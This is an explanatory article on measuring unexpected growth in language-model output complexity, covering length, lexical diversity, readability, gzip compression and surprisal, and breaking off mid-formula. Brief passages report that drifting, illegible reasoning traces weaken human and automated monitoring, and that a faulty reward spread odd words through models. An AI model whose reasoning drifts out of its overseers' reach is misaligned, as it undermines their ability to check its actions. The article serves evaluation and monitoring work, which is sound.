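# Detecting unexpected increases in the complexity of a language model's outputs

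## What counts as an unexpected increase in output complexity

Large language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. In routine evaluation, their developers and many outside researchers run the same tests on them at set times or on each new version. Most of the tests check whether answers are correct or safe, but the text itself also changes between rounds, and sometimes it becomes longer, denser or stranger without anyone intending it.

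Output complexity refers to any stated property of generated text that makes it longer, more varied, less predictable or harder to follow. One of these properties can increase while another decreases, so the term always needs a specific measure, such as words per response or words per sentence.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The *Glossary* from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, puts a token at about 3.5 English characters. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next in a text. The software running the model then draws one of them, a step called sampling, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so the same prompt can produce a different answer each time. Low values of a setting called temperature favour the most likely tokens, while high values let less likely ones through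 more often. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0.

Operators usually put a system prompt before the user's question. This standing instruction shapes the model's overall behaviour (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025, *You've Changed*), and one line in it can change the length of every answer. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic instructed its programming assistant to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task required more (*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*).

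For each prompt, many current models write a reasoning trace (also called a chain of thought), in which they work on the problem, and then a response for the user. Either text can become more complex while the other does not, so anyone measuring complexity has to specify which they are measuring.

Training happens in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, a reward scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Some rewards come from human preferences and others from an automatic check of the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026) analysed the automatic kind in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer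 and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the reasoning trace reads. They prove that such training permits the model's language to move any distance from human language, whereas fine-tuning on example texts keeps the distance under a finite limit. The theorems do not establish how far a model drifts in practice, which probably depends on the task.

### Why evaluators watch for it

The most obvious reason to detect these increases is cost. OpenAI charges $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5, twice the price of GPT-5.4. If a service sends a million responses a month and their average length gradually grows from 400 to 600 tokens, its monthly bill for output rises from $12,000 to $18,000.

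Complex outputs are also harder for people to read. Programmers who work with Claude have nicknamed its compressed, jargon-heavy English "Claudish". According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng built a translator that turns it back into ordinary prose, and it has drawn over a million views on X.

Hard-to-read reasoning traces also weaken oversight, because people and monitoring programs read traces for signs of what a model is about to do. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning, from an evaluation by the research organisation METR, that includes the line "Ear illusions." and little that a human could act on. Odd text can also be an early sign of a training fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the spread of creature words through its models to a faulty reward.

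### What evaluators compare with what

During training, developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, and can run the same prompts on each. This comparison is the most informative because the developer knows what happened between two checkpoints, but outsiders can make it only if they train the model themselves. The results also apply only to one training run. Sullivan and Koller found that runs with the same starting model and dataset developed different linguistic habits.

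A second comparison is between consecutive releases. Nearly everything may differ between them, including the training data, rewards, recommended settings and tokenizer. Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.7 tends to be "quite verbose" compared with its predecessor, Opus 4.6, but no single difference stands out as the cause.

The third comparison is between outputs from one named service on different dates. Whether the model stays the same between those dates depends on what the name refers to. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, and OpenAI offers snapshots so that customers can lock one in. For GPT-5.5, it lists both the short name gpt-5.5 and the dated gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Short names can be aliases, which a provider may redirect to newer snapshots, but according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the undated names of its models from the 4.6 generation onwards are fixed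 snapshots.

A fixed model snapshot can still start to behave differently, because the request router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around it can change while its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same. Anthropic calls such an update the most likely cause when a stable model's behaviour changes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar change in a Claude model of that generation, and concludes that fixed weights do not guarantee fixed behaviour. In June the model used its reasoning on 59 per cent of runs, but in the configuration that the study recovered later, it did so on every run.

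Services without such a guarantee can change in more ways. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization (storing the weights at lower precision to save money), a new system prompt, further reinforcement learning, and routing errors that send requests to a misconfigured server. Such changes seem common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (the addresses programs send requests to) every hour for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 of them.

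### Four conditions

Output complexity has increased unexpectedly if a stated measure of it rises on matched prompts by more than the baseline varies, and no known change gave the evaluator reason to expect the rise. The baseline is the set of earlier outputs that the evaluator compares with the new ones.

A hypothetical example shows what each condition does. An evaluator sends 200 prompts to a model every month, and the average response grows from 180 tokens in September to 210 in October, a rise of 17 per cent.

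If an evaluator reports that answers "have become more complex" without naming the measure, a colleague who finds fewer words per sentence can report the opposite, and neither can refute the other. General impressions don't solve this problem, because the people who form them also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1,260,967 blind votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and includes only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes still rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against a mean share of 17.1 per cent, and the rise persisted after controlling for the prompts and the interface. Voters were judging quality, not complexity, but a panel asked whether answers feel more convoluted than last year would probably drift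 in a similar way.

If the prompts are not matched between months, the average output length can rise even when no individual question gets a longer answer than before. For example, an evaluator might draw 200 fresh prompts each month from those that users send. In both months, answers to short factual questions average 120 tokens and answers to coding questions average 320. If the share of coding questions grows from 30 to 45 per cent, the overall average rises from 180 to 210 tokens. The cause is data drift, a change over time in the prompts that reach the model. A probe set, a fixed list of prompts that the evaluator reruns unchanged, prevents it.

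Both the settings and the wording have to match. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked no different from those of a model trained on correct advice until the harmful share passed three-quarters. With reasoning off, the answers shifted steadily as that share grew. Kaplan measured alignment, not complexity, but the same difficulty applies to complexity, because a September run with reasoning and an October run without it test different things.

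The baseline condition guards against false alarms, which are reports of a change when nothing relevant has changed. If three September runs of the unchanged model had averaged 172, 180 and 214 tokens, then 210 in October would be unremarkable. Kaplan builds this check into a null test, which compares two independent samples of the same model, so any gap between them is noise. The samples should also span more than one day. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots scored the same political items day after day, and every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. For the presidential actions, the extra gap was 0.08 to 0.20 points. The study shuffled the order of its items between days, which may account for some of this, but an evaluator with only same-day repeats would have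 mistaken ordinary daily variation for a real change.

Finally, the evaluator may have overlooked an announcement. If the service moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 between the two rounds, the evaluator should expect a higher token count. Anthropic wrote in its launch notes that Opus 4.7 uses an updated tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, and that the same input can produce roughly 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens. At the top of that range, 180 tokens become 243 without any added words, so an average of 210 needs no further explanation, but an average of 300 does. Only the part of an increase that exceeds the predicted amount is unexpected.

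Which changes are known depends on who is testing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said they could not share details when asked about suspected changes. An outsider may therefore log a change as unexpected when the provider had planned it for months. Evaluators inside a company have the reverse problem, because after the fact they can find some change to explain almost any rise. Writing down their predictions before the run helps protect against this and takes little effort.

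A rise can meet all four conditions without its cause being known. It may be a behavioural shift, a change in what the model itself produces for the same prompts under the same conditions. It may also be a test artefact, a change in the measured value that comes from a still unnoticed problem in how the test was built, run or scored.

### Difficulty, quality, variability and capability

Task difficulty, which is a property of the prompt, is one of four other properties that are easy to confuse with output complexity. Deciding whether 8,051 is prime takes a fair amount of arithmetic, but "no" is a complete answer. Listing soups is easy, but the list can run to pages.

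More complex outputs can be better or worse. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it smarter on hard problems. The company added word limits to its system prompt, then withdrew the instruction when later line-by-line testing showed a 3 per cent drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Padding, however, adds tokens without improving the answer. Someone therefore has to read the answers to judge whether an increase in length is good or bad.

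Variability between answers is the spread across repeated runs of one prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measured it by running each combination of model and prompt 20 or 30 times, at temperatures of 0.0 and 0.7. If one model's answers are always between 175 and 185 tokens long and another's range from 40 to 320, both can average 180 tokens and so be equally complex by mean length, but the second model is far more variable.

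Capability is what a model can do, and behaviour is what it does on a given prompt. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* made this distinction in response to claims that GPT-4 had deteriorated between March and June 2023. It argued that capabilities come from pretraining, which is expensive and happens once, while frequent fine-tuning can bring them out or suppress them, so we should expect capabilities to stay stable and behaviour to shift. The distinction holds up better than the explanation of where capabilities come from, because reinforcement learning now contributes more to them. Sullivan and Koller argue that on sufficiently new tasks it produces behaviour that nobody could have drawn out of the pretrained model, with strange language as a side effect. A change in style after such training might come with a new ability or with none, and the text alone shows only that behaviour has changed.

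### Three answers to one question

Can one put hot soup straight into the fridge? Each of these invented answers has 25 words.

- Plain: "Yes. Pour it into shallow containers first, so it cools quickly. A deep pot stays warm for hours, and bacteria can grow in warm soup."
- Padded: "Great question! The short answer to your question is yes: it is fine to put the hot soup in the fridge, so yes, go ahead."
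- Dense: "Yes, depth-gated. Decant shallow pre-chill: surface area drives cooldown. Deep-pot core lags hours warm-side, pathogen growth window open. Batch split closes it. No counter-rest needed."

Which is the most complex?

| Measure | Plain | Padded | Dense |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Words | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Different words | 23 | 19 | 25 |
| Letters per word | 4.2 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| Words per sentence | 8.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
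| Tokens, estimated at 3.5 characters each | 38 | 35 | 53 |

The answers have the same number of words. The padded answer has the most words per sentence and the dense one has the fewest, because it consists of clipped fragments. Ranking the answers by letters per word reverses this order. If a model moved from the plain style to the dense one, an evaluator who tracked only sentence length would record that its writing had become simpler.

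The tie depends on counting hyphenated words such as "depth-gated" as one word, as the table does. If they are split, the dense answer has 30 words and is the longest of the three. It also has the highest estimated token count, so shorthand can make an answer longer. Sullivan and Koller quote a real example of Claudish, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land," which takes seven words to say what plain English says in four, "Only owners can merge."

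"Hard to follow" also has no single measure, although most people would pick the dense answer as the hardest to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers have defined legibility inconsistently. Some define it as how well a weaker checker can catch bad answers, and others as whether a human can read and follow the reasoning, often with an AI judge standing in for the human. An engineer who reads such shorthand all day may find the dense answer clear, so anyone reporting a legibility score also has to specify the reader.

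## Length, vocabulary and sentence structure

The measures of output complexity that are fastest to compute need only the text. A program counts characters, words, syllables or sentences and divides one count by another, so an evaluator can score a whole probe set in seconds. Most of these measures predate language models and were designed for essays and schoolbooks. Some fall when complexity rises, and several vocabulary measures also change with the length of the text.

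### Characters, words and tokens

Characters are the most stable unit of length, because two programs will give the same count unless one leaves out spaces. The dense soup answer is by far the longest in characters, with 185 against 133 for the plain answer and 121 for the padded one, although all three have 25 words. Words are closer to what a reader notices, but counting them requires rules for hyphens, numbers and web addresses. Tokens determine the bill but are a poor unit for comparing models with different tokenizers. It makes sense to record all three and to base claims about the writing on characters or words.

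The mean alone can't show whether many responses grew a little or a few grew a lot. Suppose each of 200 responses has 180 tokens in September, and the mean rises to 210 in October. If every response grew by 30 tokens, the median (the middle value when lengths are sorted) is also 210. If 180 responses stayed the same and 20 grew to 480 tokens, the mean is still 210, but the median stays at 180. The 95th percentile, the smallest length that at least 95 per cent of responses do not exceed, rises from 180 to 480. A general change of style would fit the first pattern, while the second looks more like a fault on particular prompts.

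Upper percentiles of response length stop showing growth once responses reach the maximum length the evaluator allows, because anything longer is cut off. Evaluators should therefore report the share of responses that hit the limit alongside the percentiles.

### Why a longer answer can look simpler

The type-token ratio of a text is V/N, where V is the number of distinct words and N is the total number of words. Linguists call each distinct word a type and each occurrence of a word a token. This older sense of "token" is unrelated to a language model's tokens. The plain soup answer has 23 distinct words out of 25, so its ratio is 0.92.

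Suppose that answer continues for another 25 words: "Leave the lids off until the soup is cold, then cover it. If you need it in a hurry, stand the pot in iced water." The addition has 21 distinct words, a ratio of 0.84, but only 16 of them are new because "soup", "pot", "it", "in" and "a" have already appeared. The full answer therefore has 39 distinct words among 50, and its ratio of 0.78 is lower than that of either half. This is almost as low as the padded answer's 0.76, although the extra sentences contain no padding.

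The type-token ratio falls as nearly any text gets longer, because writers keep repeating "the", "in" and the words for their subject. If a model's responses grow longer between two rounds, the ratio will usually fall even if the model draws on the same vocabulary as before. An evaluator who reads a low ratio as a sign of simple writing would then report that the outputs had become simpler.

The easiest way to control for length is to compare texts of equal length. *Do Massively Pretrained Language Models Make Better Storytellers?* (See et al., 2019) compared 150-word stories from two models with human stories cut to the same length. The human stories had a ratio of 60.0 per cent. One model reached only 42.4 per cent when it sampled each word from its ten most likely candidates, and length cannot explain that gap. The other model, a small version of GPT-2, had trained on 45 times as much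 data but was almost as repetitive at the same setting. With more candidates, both models approached the human figure. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to keep sampling settings fixed between rounds.

### Correcting for length

Cutting every response to the same length discards text, so linguists have been looking for formulas that correct for length instead for more than a century, as Bestgen recounts in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*.

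A simple correction can overshoot. *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* (2025) uses the corrected type-token ratio, which divides V by the square root of 2N. This ratio rises from 3.25 for the plain soup answer to 3.90 for the longer, 50-word version, whereas the uncorrected ratio falls.

The Maas index uses logarithms:

Maas index = (log N − log V) / (log N)²

The numerator of the Maas index equals minus the logarithm of the type-token ratio, so it grows as the ratio falls. The denominator also grows with text length, which offsets part of this increase. Lower values mean a more varied vocabulary, so the index falls when this kind of complexity rises, and an alarm triggered only by increases will miss the change.

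If one response has 120 distinct words among 200 and another has 200 among 400, the type-token ratio falls by 17 per cent, from 0.60 to 0.50, but the Maas index rises by only 6 per cent, from 0.0182 to 0.0193. These Maas values use natural logarithms. Base 10 logarithms make them 2.3 times as large, so two programs can give different values for the same text.

The Measure of Textual Lexical Diversity (MTLD) takes a different approach and records how many words a text can run for, on average, before its type-token ratio drops to 0.72. The program starts at the first word and recalculates the ratio as it adds words. When the ratio falls below 0.72, it closes the segment and starts a new one. Leftover words at the end count as a fraction of a segment, according to how far their ratio has fallen from 1 towards 0.72. The program then makes a second pass from the last word back to the first. *PSI-Bench*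 (2026), an evaluation of programs that simulate patients with depression, gives this formula:

MTLD = ½ × (N / F forward + N / F backward)

F is the number of segments in each pass. In a 300-word response, for example, the forward pass might complete four segments and leave some words with a ratio of 0.86. These words count as half a segment because 0.86 is halfway from 1 to 0.72, so F is 4.5 and N/F is 66.7. If F is 5 in the backward pass, N/F is 60, and the MTLD is the average of the two values, 63.3. Higher values mean a more varied vocabulary.

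MTLD does not work on short texts. The dense soup answer never repeats a word, so F is zero and MTLD is undefined. *PSI-Bench* applies the measure only to conversations in which the patient produces at least 100 words.

### Sentence length, parse depth and the Flesch score

Mean sentence length is the number of words divided by the number of sentences. See and colleagues call it a simple but effective indicator of readability and syntactic complexity. However, it gives the same score to these two sentences, which have 11 words each:

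- "The cook who runs the kitchen that supplies the school called."
- "The cook called, the kitchen closed and the school went home."

The first sentence is harder because the reader has to wait until the last word to learn what the cook did. A dependency parse captures this difference by linking every word to the word it depends on, which forms a tree, usually with the main verb at the top. The depth of the parse is the largest number of links between the top and any other word. The first sentence has a depth of six, because its longest chain runs from "called" through "cook", "runs", "kitchen", "supplies" and "school" to the last "the". The second has a depth of three, but some parsers give it four because they attach each joined clause to the one before it instead of to the first. A depth score should therefore always come with the parser's name and version.

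Neither measure shows whether a model keeps reusing the same constructions. To test this, See and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and counted the distinct sequences of three. GPT-2 matched human writing in the variety of its three-word phrases when it could choose from 600 candidates at each step, but it needed 6,000 to match the variety of grammatical patterns.

The Flesch reading-ease formula combines sentence length with word length:

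Score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Like the Maas index, the Flesch Reading Ease score falls as text becomes more complex. Plain English scores in the 60s, and scores below 30 suggest very difficult prose. The related Flesch–Kincaid grade level uses the same two measures, words per sentence and syllables per word, but rises for harder texts.

The score depends mainly on word length. One extra syllable in every ten words lowers it by 8.5 points, and the average sentence would have to grow by more than eight words to lower it as much.

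### Scoring the three soup answers

| Measure | A higher value means | Plain | Padded | Dense |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Words | longer | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Type-token ratio | more varied | 0.92 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Maas index | less varied | 0.0080 | 0.0265 | 0 |
| Words per sentence | longer sentences | 8.3 | 12.5 | 5.0 |
| Flesch score | easier | 87 | 96 | 53 |

Type-token ratio ranks the dense answer as the most complex and the padded answer as the least. Sentence length ranks the answers in the reverse order. The Flesch score includes sentence length but still rates the dense answer the hardest to read, because its extra syllables lower its score by 51 points relative to the padded answer, while its shorter sentences raise it by only 8.

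Much of that depends on how the program counts hyphenated compounds. If it splits them into separate words, the dense answer's Flesch score rises from 53 to 77, although the text is no easier to read. If a model began using more hyphenated jargon, its score could rise or fall a lot depending on this rule.

### Code, lists, tables, mathematics and other languages

Many responses in routine evaluations are not plain prose. A function with 60 words of code and no full stops counts as a single 60-word sentence, and at 1.5 syllables per word it gets a Flesch reading ease score of 19, which means very difficult, regardless of what it does. Vocabulary measures make the same function look simple, because programmers repeat variable names on purpose. Indentation increases the character count but not the word count, and a parser trained on prose will produce a useless parse tree for code.

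List items without full stops can inflate measured sentence length. A program may read eight five-word items as one 40-word sentence, which lowers the Flesch score by 35.5 points compared with eight separate sentences. A model that switches from paragraphs to bullet points then seems to write longer sentences. Treating every line break as the end of a sentence mostly solves this.

Table borders add characters and tokens but no words. A column of "yes" and "no" lowers the type-token ratio, while a column of prices raises it because each different number counts as a new word. Mathematical notation also distorts these measures, since syllable counts mean little for symbols and models often write fractions with the markup command "frac". The reader sees only a line between two numbers, but a program that doesn't remove markup counts "frac" as vocabulary.

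The evaluator should first split the response by format, then apply the prose measures to the prose and count lines of code, list items and table rows separately. Tracking each format's share is also useful, because a shift from prose to tables is itself a change in the output.

Each language needs its own baseline. Chinese and Japanese do not normally put spaces between words, so the word count depends on the program that splits the text into words. German writes many compounds as one word ("Kühlschranktür" for "fridge door"), which lowers the word count and raises the number of syllables per word. Flesch's weights suit only English. LIX, a Swedish alternative, avoids counting syllables by adding the average sentence length to the percentage of words with more than six letters, but it still counts long compounds as difficult.

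Languages with many word endings have higher type-token ratios because each form of a word counts as distinct. Merging the forms under one dictionary entry reduces this effect. Whether to merge them also matters in English. Kendro, Maloney and Jarvis (2025), in *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, merged them, whereas Bestgen counted "be", "is" and "was" as three words, so their scores are not comparable even where the formula is the same.

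### How well the scores match readers' judgements

The evidence for readability formulas comes from prose written by people. SMOG, which is related to the Flesch formula, counts words of three or more syllables to estimate how many years of schooling a reader needs to understand a text. Its estimates correlated at 0.985 with the grades of readers who had fully understood the test passages, with a standard error of about 1.5 grades.

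That figure probably depends on the tendency of edited prose to use long words and long sentences for difficult ideas. The formula does not measure meaning. Scrambling the words within each sentence of the plain soup answer leaves its word count, type-token ratio, sentence length and Flesch score unchanged. A model whose writing drifted towards nonsense could therefore keep a good readability score.

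There is some evidence that vocabulary measures track difficulty. *Text Complexity Classification Based on Linguistic Information* (2020) analysed texts for learners of English at several levels of difficulty and found strong differences in MTLD between the levels. Bestgen compared the measures with professional ratings of learners' essays. At the usual threshold of 0.72, MTLD correlated with the ratings at 0.28 in one set of 188 essays and at 0.45 in another of 223, so it accounted for about 8 and 20 per cent of the differences in ratings. But those ratings were of quality, and the more varied essays tended to get better marks, so a rise in MTLD could equally well come from a model that has started to write better.

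Readers may not consciously notice such changes. Kendro and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and Laporte in which people could not reliably tell stories by ChatGPT from stories by humans. GPT-3.5's stories had a less varied vocabulary than the human ones, and GPT-4's had a more varied one. None of these studies had people rate how hard a chatbot's responses were to follow, so for that question the scores are best used to choose which responses to read.

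### Length and vocabulary in model outputs

Kendro and colleagues show how much these measures can differ between ChatGPT models. They asked 240 people and four of the models to write an essay on whether broad knowledge is better than specialisation, and collected 30 essays from each model. GPT-4 wrote the longest essays and GPT-4.5 the shortest.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) measures variety independently of length by calculating the ratio of distinct words to total words in every run of 50 consecutive words and taking the mean. On this measure, o4-mini came first and GPT-4.5 second, with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tied behind them. Someone who moved from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would have received shorter essays with fewer distinct words in total but less repetition in any given stretch, so two measures of complexity fell while a third rose. The models are several generations old and the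 study used only one prompt, so the ranking is weak evidence about current products, but the measures could disagree in the same way again.

The models' essays were also longer and more varied than the human ones. *GenTREC* (2025) reports the opposite for documents that a model wrote to test search engines. The model's documents had an MTLD of 60.03, against 77.51 for human documents in an established collection, and the human documents were also more varied on the other measures. Differences between the human writers probably explain part of the conflict. Kendro and colleagues recruited participants online, half of whom were writing in a second language, while the search collection consists largely of published news and official documents. Because a comparison with human writing depends on whose writing is used, the model's own earlier outputs make a better baseline for detecting change.

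### Comparing responses of different lengths

Bestgen tested whether ten vocabulary measures gave the same scores after learners' essays were shortened in four ways. One way was to keep one random word from every two, three or four consecutive words, so that the shorter versions drew on the whole essay. A program repeated this selection 10,000 times. Bestgen then calculated the share of the variation in scores that came from the essays themselves, where 1 means that length made no difference. The type-token ratio and the Maas index did extremely poorly, although *Do LLMs have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?* had chosen Maas for its low sensitivity to length. MATTR and MTLD almost always scored above 0.90.

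A measure called HD-D had the best result, scoring at least 0.9993 in six of Bestgen's eight comparisons. HD-D is the expected type-token ratio of a random sample of words from the text, usually 42. If a word occurs f times in a text of N words, the probability that the sample includes it is 1 − C(N − f, 42) / C(N, 42), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. HD-D is the sum of these probabilities over all distinct words, divided by 42.

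HD-D has another advantage for chatbot responses, which often end by repeating how they began. It reflects this repetition because it samples words from the whole text, while MATTR and MTLD use only one stretch at a time. MATTR also gives less weight to words near the start and end of a text, as Bestgen (2025) explains in *Estimating lexical diversity using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)*. With a 50-word window, the first word of a long response is counted in one window, while a word in the middle is counted in 50.

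*Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity* (2024) discusses a simpler proposal to count the distinct words in a fixed-length section from the middle of each text. For chatbot responses, this would discard the opening and closing, where much of the padding tends to be.

All of these measures depend on a setting, such as the size of the draw or the window. Bestgen found that one essay could be more varied than another at a small setting and less varied at a large one, so the evaluator has to fix the setting before the first round. For HD-D, Bestgen suggests either 42 words or the length of the shortest text. For repeated evaluations, 42 is the better choice because the shortest response will differ every month. Dima and colleagues, who use MTLD and the Maas index to tell models apart, note that researchers disagree about the best measure and are often advised to use more than one. HD-D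 and MTLD would be a sensible pair for responses of at least 100 words.

Mean sentence length, mean parse depth and the Flesch score are based on averages, so they can also be compared between responses of different lengths, though they are erratic for responses with only two or three sentences. Maximum parse depth tends to rise with the number of sentences, because each one is another chance for a deep parse, so it can't be compared this way.

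The standard version of HD-D requires at least 42 words, and MTLD is unreliable for responses shorter than that. The soup answers are below this length, and their type-token ratios are comparable only because each answer has exactly 25 words.

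## Compressibility and surprisal

To detect scrambled sentences, an evaluator needs to measure how predictable the text is, because word counts and readability formulas can't detect them. A compressor such as gzip estimates predictability from repetition within the text, while a language model also uses patterns it learned from other texts. Both measures rise as text becomes less predictable, but their results sometimes differ.

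### The shortest program that prints a text

The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A program can print "ab" 16 times with a short instruction to repeat it, but the shortest program that prints 32 letters and digits picked at random usually has to contain all 32. The choice of programming language changes the result by at most a fixed amount, however long the text is. This amount hardly matters for a book, but it can exceed the length of a chatbot's whole response.

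No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity for every text. It isn't enough to try every program, from the shortest up, until one prints the text, because some programs never stop and there is no general way to identify them in advance.

No other method can calculate complexity for every text either. Suppose a program one million bits long could do it. A slightly longer program could use it to go through all possible texts in order and print the first one with a complexity above two million bits. But that text's complexity can't be above two million bits, because the second program prints it and is only a little more than a million bits long. The first program therefore cannot exist.

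A compressor gives an upper bound on a text's Kolmogorov complexity. The compressed file and its decompressor together form a program that prints the text, so their combined length is at least the Kolmogorov complexity, but it can be far greater. For example, a few lines of code can print the first million digits of pi, but gzip finds almost no useful repetition in them and saves space mainly because ten digits need fewer bits than a full character set. A long text that compresses very well must therefore have low Kolmogorov complexity for its length, but a text that compresses badly may also have low complexity.

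### How gzip shortens a text

gzip replaces repeated strings with references to their earlier occurrences and then stores the result in as few bits as it can. Take the 45-character text "Stir the soup, cool the soup, cover the soup."

1. gzip keeps the first 19 characters, "Stir the soup, cool", because no string of three or more characters in them repeats.
2. The next 13 characters, from the space before "the" to the "co" of "cover", match an earlier string. gzip replaces them with an instruction to go back 15 characters and copy 13.
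3. It keeps "ve".
4. The next ten characters, "r the soup", match the end of "Stir" and the two words after it, so gzip writes an instruction to go back 31 characters and copy ten.
5. It keeps the full stop.
6. It converts the remaining characters and the instructions to bits with a Huffman code, which can give common symbols shorter codes than rare ones.

The second match starts in the middle of a word because gzip compares bytes rather than words. It searches up to 32,768 bytes back and ignores matches shorter than three bytes. The two copy instructions take 15 bits each and replace characters that would have taken 104 and 80 bits.

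The compression ratio is the compressed size divided by the original size, so higher values mean less repetition. The soup sentence shrinks from 45 bytes to 27, but gzip adds 18 bytes of header and checksum to every file, which brings the total back to 45 bytes and the ratio to 1.00, even though half the sentence is a repeat.

Papers define "compression ratio" in conflicting ways. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) describes it as compressed size over original size, but its formula and results use the inverse, so higher values mean more repetition. *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models* (2023) uses the fraction of the original size that compression removes. If a text shrinks from 1,000 bytes to 400, its ratio is 0.40 under the usual definition (compressed over original), 2.5 under the inverse, and 0.60 as the fraction removed.

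### Short texts and texts of unequal length

The 18 extra bytes add 0.14 to the ratio of the plain soup answer (133 characters) and 0.10 to that of the dense answer (185 characters), but they would add only 0.006 to that of a 3,000-character response. Subtracting them doesn't make the ratios comparable, because the compressor also has little earlier material to copy from in a short text. The ratio therefore tends to fall as a text gets longer, just as the type-token ratio does.

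*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* compressed a single file of 500 news articles averaging 452 words, then a file containing only the first three sentences of each article. Converted to compressed size over original size, the ratio was 0.38 for the full articles and 0.42 for the openings, so the shorter text compressed less well even though the writers and subjects were the same.

The same study compared news summaries from six models. StableLM's summaries were the longest and scored as the most repetitive, probably partly because of their length. When the study cut all summaries to the length of the shortest, StableLM was still one of the two most repetitive models. For routine evaluation, it is better to choose a length in advance, such as the first 2,000 bytes, and report how many responses were too short to include.

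The evaluator also has to decide whether to compress responses separately or together. If every response opens with the same stock paragraph, this repetition will reduce the compressed size only if the responses are compressed together. But gzip can only find repeats within its 32,768-byte window, so the order of the responses in a joint file affects the result. Each round should use the same order and the same amount of text per response.

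### What gzip detects in artificial grammars

There is some evidence that gzip tracks syntactic complexity. Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, generated sequences from six artificial grammars. Each grammar has rules that expand a category into other categories or tokens, as an English sentence expands into a noun phrase and a verb phrase. A category can have more than one possible expansion, each with its own probability. The simplest grammar had 3 categories and 20 tokens, with at most two expansions per category and two items per expansion. The most complex had 100 categories and 2,000 tokens, with up to 100 expansions per category and 30 items per expansion.

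The median compression ratio rose at every step, from 0.11 for the simplest grammar to 0.61 for the most complex. All sequences had the same number of tokens, so length can't explain the rise. Vocabulary size can't fully explain it either, because in a second set of grammars Pandey fixed the vocabulary at 300 tokens and the ratio still rose from 0.11 to 0.47.

Inferring the grammar from the compression ratio is much less reliable. A grammar with 10 categories and 500 tokens had a ratio of 0.32, and one with 30 categories and 200 tokens had 0.40, although the second also allowed three times as many options per category and twice as many items per option. The sequences were also meaningless strings of numbers, and the grammars that produced them differed greatly. A language model that starts to nest its clauses a little more deeply changes its syntax far less, so its compression ratio may change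 too little to notice.

Pandey found that code compresses much better than natural language in real data. A model that adds more code to its responses can therefore lower its compression ratio without changing its prose, which is another reason to separate the formats first.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* replaced each word with its part of speech before compressing the text, to measure sentence patterns more directly. For the news summaries, this version detected more differences between human and model writing than any other score compared.

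### Surprisal, cross-entropy and perplexity

The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability a model assigns to that token given the preceding text. Tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have surprisals of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

The mean, 2 bits per token, is the text's cross-entropy under that model. Perplexity is 2 raised to this mean, so here it is 2² = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if choosing among four equally likely tokens.

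Many programs use natural logarithms instead, so they report a mean surprisal of 1.39 for the same text. The perplexity is still 4, because it is then e to the power of 1.39. Mean surprisals are comparable only in the same unit, and both mean surprisal and perplexity are comparable only under the same model and tokenizer.

When evaluators summarise many responses, they should average the surprisals rather than the perplexities, because a few strange responses can dominate an average of perplexities. If one response has a mean surprisal of 2 bits and another has 6, their perplexities are 4 and 64, which average 34. Their average surprisal is 4 bits, which corresponds to a perplexity of only 16.

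Response length also affects average surprisal, because the first tokens of a text make up a larger share of a short response. These tokens usually have high surprisal, since the model has little context for them. Putting the user's prompt before the response reduces this effect, as long as the evaluator scores only the response. It also stops the score from rising merely because an answer repeats an unusual name from the question.

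### The reference model and the tested model

Surprisal is calculated from a model's probabilities. To detect change, these should come from a separate reference model that stays fixed between rounds, because the tested model's own probabilities measure how likely that model was to produce the text.

Before the tested model draws a token, its uncertainty is the entropy of its next-token distribution:

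H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

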